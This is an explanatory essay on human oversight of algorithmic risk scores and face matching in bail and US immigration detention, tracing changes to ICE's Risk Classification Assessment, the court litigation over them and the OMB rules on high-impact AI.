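# Human oversight of automated risk scores and matches in immigration enforcement and release decisions

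## How a risk score becomes a decision to detain or release

Courts, probation services and immigration agencies decide every day whether to detain or release people, and software now contributes to many of these decisions. Some of this software consists of risk assessment instruments, which are formulas or models that turn recorded facts about a person into a score for a future event, such as missing a court date or reoffending. Other systems match a face, voice or name to a record the agency already holds. Governments usually answer criticism of such software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Requiring an official to act before the output takes effect is called having a human in the loop. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that US policymakers increasingly treat this as the standard safeguard.

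### From arrest to outcome

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk instrument. The version it examines was used from 2016 to early 2020. After an arrest, the pretrial services agency collected recorded facts: the defendant's current age, age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges, and whether the defendant was already on probation or parole. The agency gave each fact a number of points and added them into two scores, one from 0 to 73 for failing to appear in court and one from 0 to 30 for a new arrest. It then converted each score to a scale of 1 to 6.

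A fixed table then turned the two scores into a recommendation. For the lowest scores, about 25% of cases, the recommendation was release without conditions. For middling scores, it was release with regular check-ins, by phone in about 11% of cases and in person in 48%. A score of 6 for new arrests led to a recommendation to detain, whatever the other score was. With a supervisor's approval, a pretrial services officer could propose overriding the recommendation. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always toward detention. The judge received all this in a short report, along with facts that the formula left out, such as the details of the charge and the defendant's address. The judge could release the defendant, attach conditions, set money bail or order detention. Any later review started from the judge's order.

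The Public Safety Assessment and the Risk Classification Assessment follow broadly the same sequence. The first is a nine-factor score for US bail hearings. The second belongs to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains people for deportation.

The threshold is the score at which a person's risk category changes, and choosing it is a policy decision. In the notation of Angelova et al., the recommendation is release whenever *a(X)* ≤ *s*, where *a(X)* is the score computed from the recorded facts *X* and *s* is the threshold officials choose. By raising *s*, officials can release more people without any new information about them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, calls this choice normative. Data alone cannot determine whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending makes a person "high risk".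 A low threshold produces more false positives, people wrongly flagged as a risk, and a high one produces more false negatives, people wrongly rated low risk.

The wording of the recommendation also matters, apart from the score behind it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright considers the results consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge who releases someone against advice presumably has more to explain if the release goes badly.

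### Predicting an event and matching a record

A match concerns who a person is now. Face recognition software converts each photograph into a template, a numerical summary of the face, and compares two templates to obtain a similarity score. A score above the threshold counts as a match. In a one-to-one comparison, the software checks a traveller against a single stored photograph. In a one-to-many search, it compares one photograph with a whole database, so each extra record adds another chance of a false match. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of ten million records would return ten false matches on average. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) explains that operators therefore need stricter thresholds for searches.

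On images of the quality that governments typically use, modern face recognition algorithms reportedly miss fewer than 1% of true matches and falsely match fewer than one pair in a million. Both error rates rise when the photographs are poor. No instrument for predicting conduct is nearly as accurate. A match is also already right or wrong on the day of the decision, and fingerprints or a genuine document may show which. A forecast that someone will abscond can't be checked that day, and if the person is detained, it can never be checked, because no one can observe what they would have done if released.

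### What the reviewer is free to do

The term "human in the loop" covers several different roles. A bail judge who receives a score as advice decides the case and may ignore the score. In other systems, an official who departs from the output must write down reasons or get a supervisor's signature, so agreeing takes less work than disagreeing. Some agencies let the output take effect immediately, and an official reviews it only if the person appeals. A rule can also make the score binding, so the official who signs the order cannot depart from it.

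*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares control in the loop, where a person acts on each case, with control over the loop, where a person supervises the system as a whole. It rates control in the loop as the strongest and slowest, and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping as the number of cases grows. Control over the loop can handle a large number of cases, but it detects harm to individuals late.

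Officials need more than formal authority to oversee a risk score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for oversight, distinguishes monitoring, which means noticing that something is wrong, from intervention, which means having the opportunity and resources to stop or change the output. An official who has full authority but sees only a one-line summary can't monitor the score properly, and an official who spots a mistake but isn't allowed to depart from the score can't intervene. Here, meaningful human involvement means review by someone with the authority, information and time to reach a different decision. Green (2021) doubts that agencies should be allowed to assume their oversight meets these conditions. He would require them to justify the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for democratic approval before adoption.

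### Why most of the people flagged may be harmless

Suppose an agency uses a risk tool to score 1,000 people, 100 of whom would abscond if released. The tool correctly classifies 70% of those who would abscond and 70% of those who would not.

| | Would abscond | Would comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 340 people flagged, 270 (79%) would have complied. The share is this high because of the base rate, meaning how common the predicted event is in the whole group. Compliant people outnumber absconders nine to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces more wrong flags than correct ones. If 500 of the 1,000 would abscond, the same tool would flag 500 people and be wrong about only 150 of them.

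A flagged person has a 21% chance of absconding, compared with 10% for the whole group and under 5% for the people not flagged. That risk may justify a reminder call or a reporting condition, but it is a much weaker reason for detention. Overall accuracy doesn't help the reviewer much either. The tool classifies 700 of the 1,000 people correctly, while releasing everyone would be right for about 900. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point with a rarer event: if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

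Seventy per cent is a fair assumption. Researchers often measure these instruments by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or abscond has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. The tool in the example would fall near the top of that range or somewhat above it.

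### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can correct the tool's errors and can also spoil its correct outputs. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly reverse. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

If a tool errs in 10% of cases, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors but reverse 5% of its correct outputs, the final error rate is 10.5%, slightly worse than the tool alone. Reviewers miss the tool's error in 6% of all cases and reverse a correct output in another 4.5%.

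Review reduces errors only if *c*/*o* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. At a 10% error rate, reviewers must catch errors at more than nine times the rate at which they reverse correct outputs, and at a 1% error rate, more than 99 times. With a tool that errs in 30% of cases, as in the example of the 1,000 people, the same reviewers would reduce the error rate to 21.5%. Human review is therefore hardest to justify on accuracy alone when the tool is already accurate. Some models of review avoid this problem through their assumptions. For example, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) explicitly treats reviewers as always correct, which is equivalent to setting *c* to 1 and *o* to 0.

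In a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, Edakoth and colleagues showed pairs of similar faces to 801 untrained volunteers. The volunteers rejected about 91% of the false matches that came from the loosest security setting and 79% of those from the strictest. A strict threshold lets through fewer false matches, but those that remain are closer lookalikes. The volunteers accepted only 67% of the true matches, with "not sure" counted as a rejection. If those rates held in practice, review would reduce total errors only where more than about a quarter of the matches reaching the reviewer were false.

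That calculation is probably too harsh. The researchers chose the hardest true pairs, and three-quarters of the pairs each volunteer saw were false, which may have encouraged rejection. But officers in the field often see the algorithm's verdict, which the volunteers never did. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. If a false match leads to detention and a rejected true match leads to a second check, an agency could sensibly accept more errors in total to avoid false matches. The researchers conclude that human review is worth having.

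In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's real decisions with the algorithm's at the same release rate, so that a judge who was merely stricter or more lenient would not count as less accurate. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed appearances and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues, but made better use of facts missing from the formula. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

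Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to overlook what it failed to flag, lowers *c*. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system gave no warning, from commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found both kinds of error. Correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%, a difference that training or selection may explain.

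Judges may be less prone to over-relying on risk scores than critics fear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override the scores, and they see no sign of over-reliance in the available studies. But almost all of that evidence comes from American courtrooms, so it is weak evidence of how an enforcement officer would use a score with a long queue of cases and no hearing.

### Errors that appear in the record and errors that do not

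All these comparisons of judges and tools are missing the same data. A detained defendant always appears in court, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out, so nobody learns whether that person would have appeared if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It affects how tools are built as well as how they are evaluated. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes earlier bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that the tools are meant to predict. Developers could assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts, but judges may have detained them for reasons not recorded in the file.

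Researchers can't observe whether detained people would have complied if released, and a comparison between judges and an algorithm can depend almost entirely on what they assume. When Angelova and her co-authors assumed first that every detained defendant would have complied and then that none would, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. They reached a usable estimate because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would hold, and the outcomes of those people help researchers estimate how others would have behaved if released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi have extended work of this kind to immigration detention. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) identifies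 the cases that remain uncertain when researchers compare a human system with a tool acting alone. Applied to custody, these are the people whom officials detained and the tool would have released, the group that matters most to anyone who suspects that officials detain too many people.

The same gap shapes the incentives of the people who decide. A wrongful release can lead to a missed hearing and a warrant, and perhaps to a victim and a news story, all of which can be traced to the official who signed the order. A wrongful detention is harder to notice because a detained defendant appears on time whether or not detention was necessary. D'Amour describes the equivalent in lending, where a bad loan costs the lender money and shows up in the accounts, while a wrongly refused applicant bears the loss and leaves no repayment record. Angelova and her co-authors observed something like this pressure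 among judges. Those in the weaker group became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The researchers detected no resulting improvement in misconduct rates.

A wrongful match is easier to prove than a wrong risk score, since the person can show who they are. But the proof has to reach an official who will look at it and can still do something about the consequences.

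### What an appeal cannot restore

If the agency detains everyone the tool flags and reviews a case only on appeal, it detains all 270 people who were wrongly flagged. If half of them appeal and reviewers recognise the error in 40% of those appeals, 54 go free and 216 stay in custody. Reviewers never see the cases of the 30 absconders whom the tool missed, because nobody appeals against their own release.

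A court can order the release of the 54 and sometimes award money, but it cannot give back the time they lost before the hearing, and they may have lost a job or a tenancy in the first few days. Removal from the country does more damage, because the person must then fight the case from abroad, possibly without papers or a lawyer, and a judgment that permits return does not undo what happened in the meantime. A lapsed immigration status can be just as hard to repair. Until the mistake is corrected, an employer may have to dismiss the person and a university may end their enrolment. A later application that requires unbroken lawful residence can fail because of the gap, unless the authority agrees to disregard it. For such losses, the timing of a review matters as much as its quality, because even a careful review done after someone has been removed can at best protect the next person.

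## ICE's Risk Classification Assessment and the removal of its release option

In US immigration cases, ICE, the agency trying to deport someone, also makes the first decision to detain or release them, whereas bail decisions are made by judges independent of the arresting police. Since early 2013, ICE officers nationwide have used the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), which adds up points for danger and for flight risk, to help make this decision. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) puts the number of people assessed at 350,000 to 450,000 a year. ICE has a separate model, the Hurricane Score, for people it monitors outside detention.

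For several years, almost nobody outside the government knew how the RCA worked. When Evans, Koulish and their colleagues requested the scoring rules in 2014, the Department of Homeland Security replied that it had no such records. They sued, and the parties signed a settlement the day before President Trump took office in January 2017. The settlement produced more than 1,700 pages of rules, memos and training material. The researchers had also asked for the data that justified the choice of risk factors and their weights, but received none.

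### What goes into the score

An officer runs the RCA while booking a person into custody, using information from an interview and from criminal and immigration databases, which the officer must first check and update. The officer begins by recording any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy, serious illness or sole care of a child. The software then checks whether the person's immigration charges fall into a category for which Congress made detention mandatory. If they do, it recommends detention regardless of the scores.

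This legal check wrongly treated people facing removal over domestic violence or protection orders as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had left those charges out of the mandatory detention statute. ICE then told them in its paperwork that they were not entitled to a review by an immigration judge, so they had to insist on a hearing anyway to get the mistake corrected.

The public safety score comes mostly from criminal records. In the version that ICE used until January 2014, the offence that led to the person's encounter with ICE scored 2, 4, 6 or 7 points, depending on its severity, and older convictions counted for less. A charge could score points without a conviction, even after prosecutors had dropped it, though dismissed charges did not count. Drink-driving and domestic violence each scored 7, the same as intentional homicide, although the software's severity table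 listed both as low. The RCA left out these extra points when it set a security level for people already in detention, which suggests that the designers did not think the points measured danger. Suspected gang membership also scored 7, and an untested informant's word was enough to establish it. A total of up to 4 meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high.

The flight score depended more on the interview. Three or more earlier voluntary returns added 5 points, as did a final removal order with no appeal pending. The lack of a stable address added 2. A spouse or child with US citizenship subtracted 2 points, while living with close relatives, six months at the same address, a work permit and a lawyer each subtracted 1. A total of −5 or below counted as low risk, and 2 or above counted as high.

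The RCA then looked up the two risk levels in a grid. The table shows its recommendations for people who were not subject to mandatory detention and had no special vulnerability. "Detain" means detention without bond, and "bond" means detention until the person pays a deposit. "Supervisor" means that the RCA made no recommendation and left the choice to a supervisor.

| Danger | Flight risk | Until January 2014 | January 2014 to February 2015 | From February 2015 |
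|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
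| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

In the first version, none of the nine combinations led to detention without bond. From February 2015, five of them did.

### What the officer and supervisor do

The officer records whether they agree with the recommendation and gives reasons for any disagreement. A supervisor then makes the final decision. The supervisor's screen shows the person's name, age, citizenship and case status, along with the two risk levels, any vulnerability and the recommendation. Supervisors can open the individual factors behind the risk levels, but they don't have to. They must write an explanation if they reject the recommendation, but not if the RCA has left the choice to them.

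ICE does not show the RCA result to the detained person, their lawyer or the immigration judge. Someone whose detention is discretionary can ask a judge to reconsider it, but the hearing is not automatic and may not happen for weeks. According to Evans and Koulish, judges had refused bond in about 54% of these hearings since 2001. For many people, ICE's first decision therefore determines whether they stay detained.

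In February 2013, supervisors overrode the RCA in 25% of cases. They used their discretion far more often to detain than to release. The RCA recommended detention without bond for 47% of people, but supervisors ordered it for 76%. They released 10%, although the RCA had recommended release for only 0.8%. Most of these releases must have come from cases where the RCA had suggested a bond or made no recommendation.

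### Changes to the scoring before 2017

Supervisors kept overriding the RCA to follow local practice. Some field offices refused bond to everyone with a drink-driving record, while others asked for a standard $25,000. ICE headquarters responded in January 2014 by changing the scoring. It told field offices that the new version would be closer to the decisions they were already making and would reduce overrides. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE based the change on evidence that people rated low risk had committed crimes after release.

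In 2013, the RCA would have recommended release for a man whose only offence was a recent arrest for possessing cocaine, if he had a lawyer and had lived at the same address for a year with his wife, a US citizen. His arrest would have scored 2 points and his ties −5, so he would have been rated low for both danger and flight risk. In 2014 the same arrest scored 4. ICE had also lowered the top of the low-danger band from 4 to 3, so he would have been rated a medium danger, and the RCA would have left the decision to a supervisor. A supervisor who wanted to detain him would no longer have had to explain why.

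The 2014 version was more lenient in other respects. It gave more weight to family ties and property, and it began to recommend release for people rated low danger and medium flight risk. ICE was fitting the recommendations to its supervisors' habits, which included releasing some people with no criminal record.

The February 2015 changes stemmed from enforcement priorities that the Obama administration had announced the previous November. Those priorities included people who had entered the country without permission since 1 January 2014. The RCA now gave these people 14 flight points. Family and community ties could subtract at most 6, and the low-risk band ended at 1, so no recent arrival could be rated low risk. The software also stopped using several ordinary signs of flight risk, including a history of absconding. In the same version, ICE removed the bond recommendation for everyone.

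Evans and Koulish argue that the RCA had stopped measuring risk by this point. ICE's 2012 staff guidance described the tool as supporting enforcement priorities, so ICE could answer that it had never hidden this purpose. But the government's legal case for detaining people who have not been sentenced for a crime rests on flight risk and danger. A supervisor who did not open the individual factors would see only "high flight risk", even if the reason was simply that the person had arrived recently.

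### June 2017

On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the release recommendation from its Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), which could then only recommend detention or leave the decision to a supervisor. ICE also changed the RCA so that it referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. As a result, it recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of removing the release option by comparing decisions made just before the change with those made just after it, a method called regression discontinuity in time. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. The mix of people ICE arrests and the attitudes of its officers usually shift over weeks or months, so a sudden drop on the day of a software change is probably due to that change.

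Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the RCA's release recommendations. They almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, and this hardly changed after June 2017, even though the RCA was recommending detention for many more people. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who tried to release someone against the RCA's recommendation. Hausman knew of no criminal court where judges had followed a tool's detention recommendations almost every time.

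Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain this pattern. An ICE officer answers to a supervisor who works for the agency that wrote the recommendation, whereas the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues answered to no one in the agency that produced their scores. Automation bias does not explain the pattern well, because officers who trusted the software too much would also have followed its release recommendations. Paperwork does not explain much either, because officers had to give written reasons for an override in either direction and were willing to do so in order to detain.

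Hausman's comparison cannot rule out that headquarters also told officers on 5 June to detain more people, which would have produced the same drop. He also cannot separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from that of the flight-risk scoring changes ICE made at the same time, so he can show only that the new version as a whole reduced releases.

### Whether the officers changed first

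Koulish and his co-authors argue instead that officers turned against the release recommendations early in 2017, and that ICE then changed the software to match. Koulish and Evans (2020) examined records from ICE's New York field office in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*. Among people whom the RCA rated a low danger, the rate of supervisors' overrides rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. It fell quickly in June, once there were no release recommendations left to reject.

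Earlier data support part of this account. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, including officers' objections to the RCA's recommendations. Officers objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones. As the 2016 election approached, their objection rate rose from about 4% to almost 14%, although ICE had not changed the software. The data end in October 2016, so they cannot explain ICE's decision in June 2017.

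*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), a court declaration, makes it possible to test the two accounts against each other in New York. It gives figures for people rated low on both danger and flight risk by calendar year and as totals before and after 5 June 2017. Subtracting the earlier years from the "before" totals gives the figures for the first five months of 2017.

| Period | People rated low on both | RCA recommended release | ICE released them | ICE detained them without bond |
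|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 113 | 82 (73%) | 47 (42%) | 66 (58%) |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 (95%) | 31 (20%) | 123 (79%) |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 0 | 9 (3%) | 310 (96%) |

New York officers clearly began releasing fewer people before ICE changed the software. In early 2017 the RCA recommended release for nearly everyone in this group, yet the release rate fell to half of what it had been in 2016. Officers and supervisors rejected at least 78% of the release recommendations in those five months, compared with at least 43% the year before. Detention without bond rose from 58% to 96% in total, and more than half of that rise came before the change. The rate rose again afterwards, but the numbers are small, and some of that increase may have continued the spring trend.

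The New York figures also raise doubts about how much the RCA controlled decisions after June 2017. The RCA made no recommendation in at least 271 of the 322 lowest-risk cases and left the decision to a supervisor. Supervisors could have released these people without contradicting the software or explaining themselves, but they detained more than 95% of them. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group that sued ICE for these records, states on its website that the program now automatically recommends detention for all immigrants, which is not quite right for the lowest-risk group in New York.

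Hausman's national comparison is still the better evidence that the software had an effect of its own. A gradual change in officers' attitudes between February and May would have reduced releases before 5 June, but he found a sudden drop on that day. The two accounts are compatible, since officers were already moving towards detention, at least in New York, and the new version moved decisions further that way across the country. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, likewise treat changes imposed from above and resistance from officers below as separate causes. They found that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk level.

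None of these datasets can establish why ICE removed the release option. In a memo about the 2014 change, headquarters gave reducing overrides as a reason, which makes it plausible that ICE acted for the same reason in 2017. But the same orders could also have changed both the officers' decisions and the software. President Trump issued an executive order on immigration enforcement in January 2017, and in February the Secretary of Homeland Security told officers to stop distinguishing between immigration violators by priority. Telling these explanations apart would require internal records from that spring.

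In New York, the February 2015 change may have mattered more than the one in 2017. ICE released 26% of the people it assessed there in 2014 and set bond for another 14%. In 2015 it released 6% and set bond for 2%. Fewer of the people it arrested in 2015 were rated a low danger, but detention also rose among people with the same ratings. ICE detained 35% of those rated low for both danger and flight risk in 2014 and 76% in 2015. The scoring rules had changed in the meantime, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

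### ICE's defence and *Velesaca v. Decker*

ICE responded to the criticism by saying that its staff remained in charge. The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* quotes a news report in which an agency spokesman confirmed that ICE had removed the release recommendation and said that ICE personnel could override the tool. When ICE launched the RCA, it had similarly told staff that the tool did not replace local guidance and discretion on bond.

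The defence describes the procedure accurately, since supervisors have the authority to release anyone whom the law allows ICE to release. But supervisors in New York hardly ever used that authority, so it did little for detainees there. The defence is also hard to reconcile with ICE's own conduct. If officers simply made up their own minds, ICE would have gained little by removing the release option, but Hausman's results suggest that it gained a good deal.

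The New York figures became evidence in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action that the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender organisation, brought in the federal court in Manhattan in February 2020. The petitioners claimed that the New York office had a blanket no-release policy. The immigration statute and its regulations require ICE to assess each person's flight risk and danger individually when detention is discretionary. Hausman's declaration supported the claim with data on 20,433 decisions. Before 6 June 2017, the office released about 16% of people and set bond for another 13%. After that date, it released fewer than 2% and set bond for almost no one.

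These averages overstate the change in June 2017 because they include the more lenient years of 2013 and 2014. In 2016 the office released only about 6% of people. But the petitioners did not need to prove that the software had caused the detentions. Detaining 96% of the people the office's own tool rates as low risk is hard to reconcile with individual assessment.

In spring 2020, Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the petitioners were likely to succeed and granted a preliminary injunction ordering ICE's New York field office to stop applying the no-release policy. The order covered only that office. It addressed how officials made decisions and did not require ICE to restore the release recommendation.

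### How much the tool can still influence

ICE was still using the RCA in the year to September 2023. HSToday, a homeland security trade publication, summarised an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General of the two years to that month. The RCA had recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or 3%. The auditors examined 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 71% of them.

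The sample included only people whom ICE had released against the RCA's advice, so it could not show how often ICE had detained someone without good reason, which was the main concern in New York. The auditors also found that the office responsible for overseeing the RCA had disbanded in January 2017 and that ICE had never given its duties to another office. ICE removed the release option five months after the office disbanded. It is unclear whether officers still run the RCA for every arrest in 2026.

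The Risk Classification Assessment can influence a decision only where the law gives ICE a choice. Section 1226(a) of the immigration statute lets ICE detain a person, set a bond of at least $1,500 or release them on conditions. In July 2025, ICE instructed its staff to stop applying this section to people who had entered the country without inspection, however long ago they had arrived. Staff were to apply section 1225(b) instead, which requires detention and allows release only through parole, a discretionary permission that ICE grants case by case. In September 2025, the Board of Immigration Appeals adopted the same reading in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado*, which barred immigration judges from granting these people bond.

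For anyone covered by this reading, the danger and flight scores do not affect whether bond is available. Someone who has lived in the country for twenty years with a family and no criminal record is treated the same as someone who crossed the border last month. ICE had to alter the software in 2017 to stop it from recommending release, but in 2025 the agency could get a similar result by reclassifying people as subject to mandatory detention, whatever the software recommended.

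Many federal district judges rejected the government's reading and ordered bond hearings. In December 2025, the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, concluded that the government was probably wrong. But in February 2026, the Fifth Circuit sided with the government. Its rulings bind the federal courts in Texas and Louisiana, where ICE holds a large share of its detainees. Litigation continued in other circuits.

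After those two rulings, how much discretion was left for the RCA to inform depended heavily on where ICE was holding a person. People who had overstayed a visa remained under section 1226(a) everywhere, unless a criminal charge or conviction made their detention mandatory. Where courts rejected the government's reading, people who had entered without inspection could also seek bond again, but usually at a hearing before an immigration judge, who does not see the RCA result.

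## The US federal "principal basis" test for AI in immigration enforcement

The federal rules on how government agencies use AI do not apply to the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, does not regard it as AI. Eric Hysen, who was the department's chief AI officer, explained in *AI at DHS* (2024) that the RCA only applies rules that people wrote, and that the federal definition of AI excludes such software. If ICE had derived the RCA's points from data on who absconded, the tool would probably have needed testing and an impact assessment under the AI rules. Other DHS policies on technology, privacy and civil rights still applied to it.

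ICE's Hurricane Score does learn from data, so the AI rules covered it. Mijente's *Automating Deportation* (2024), a report critical of the department, described both tools as making decisions about release or electronic monitoring. Hysen said the Hurricane Score informs officers' decisions but does not make or suggest them. This difference matters legally because an agency's duties depend on how much the output counts in the decision.

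### The definition and the presumption

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued the current rules in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, including civil liberties, privacy and access to government services.

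OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact. Several closely match immigration enforcement, including law enforcement risk assessments of individuals, biometric identification, tracking a person's location, and risk assessments of foreign nationals that bear on immigration, asylum or detention.

An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular tool if an "appropriate agency official" determines that the tool does not meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can reverse that determination at any time. The agency must publish a summary of each determination and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

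If a tool is high-impact, the agency must test it before use and write an impact assessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the tool must comment on the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the tool, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, and take feedback from users and the public. It must offer people affected by the tool's decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using the tool.

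A pilot is exempt from the safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency should still apply them where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary.

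### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

Under the Biden administration, OMB had already used the phrase "a principal basis" to define "rights-impacting" AI in M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), which M-25-21 replaced. The two memorandums differ less in this wording than in how the presumption works and what agencies must do for the people affected.

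| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses that the presumption covers | AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | AI that serves as "a principal basis" for the decision |
| Who can rebut it | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, by written notice to the chief AI officer |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required, within legal limits | No such requirement |
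| Choosing a human alternative | Required where practicable, with exceptions | No such requirement |
| If the agency cannot offer an appeal | It must create another form of human oversight | No such requirement |

The change in the first row makes the presumption partly circular. Under the 2024 wording, a tool that significantly influenced detention decisions was presumed to be covered unless the agency showed that its output was not a principal basis for them. Read literally, the 2025 presumption covers only tools whose output is already a principal basis, which is the point in dispute. DHS has not relied on that reading. Its inventory still has a category for uses "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact".

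*Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB's reply to public comments on the draft of M-24-10, reports that some commenters complained the definitions would cover harmless tools, while others wanted OMB to ban predictive risk systems in immigration altogether. OMB adjusted the definitions but refused the ban, saying that agencies could manage the risks.

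### How DHS sorted its tools

Federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. DHS released its 2025 inventory in January 2026, and Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that law enforcement was the most common application. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that DHS rated high-impact, 108 that it rated not high-impact, and 46 that it presumed to be high-impact but then exempted. Many of the 46 belonged to ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

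DHS therefore rebutted the presumption in at least 47% of the cases where it applied. The true share is higher if some of the 51 high-impact uses fell outside OMB's list. DHS was already exempting uses before the new memorandum. In December 2024, Hysen reported 39 uses that affected rights or safety and 27 that he had exempted, a share of at least 41%.

Some of Hysen's exemptions are easy to defend. One covered software that warns work-permit applicants when an uploaded photograph is too poor to print. The applicant can submit the photograph anyway, and the software has no effect on the application.

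DHS revised the inventory in July 2026, so the January counts are slightly out of date. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department still had more than 50 high-impact uses, some of them not yet deployed. CBP moved an identity app for travellers from high-impact to exempt without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. DHS exempted a tool that searches visa applicants' data on the grounds that its output was not a principal basis for any decision. A screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration, the airport security agency, was reclassified as high-impact.

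### ELITE

ICE began using ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, in June 2025. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the tool's inventory entry, describes a language model that reads documents such as warrants and rap sheets (records of arrests and convictions), extracts addresses, and puts them into a standard format. Some of the documents come from ICE's enforcement database. Officers decide which of the resulting leads to act on and share those leads with other offices.

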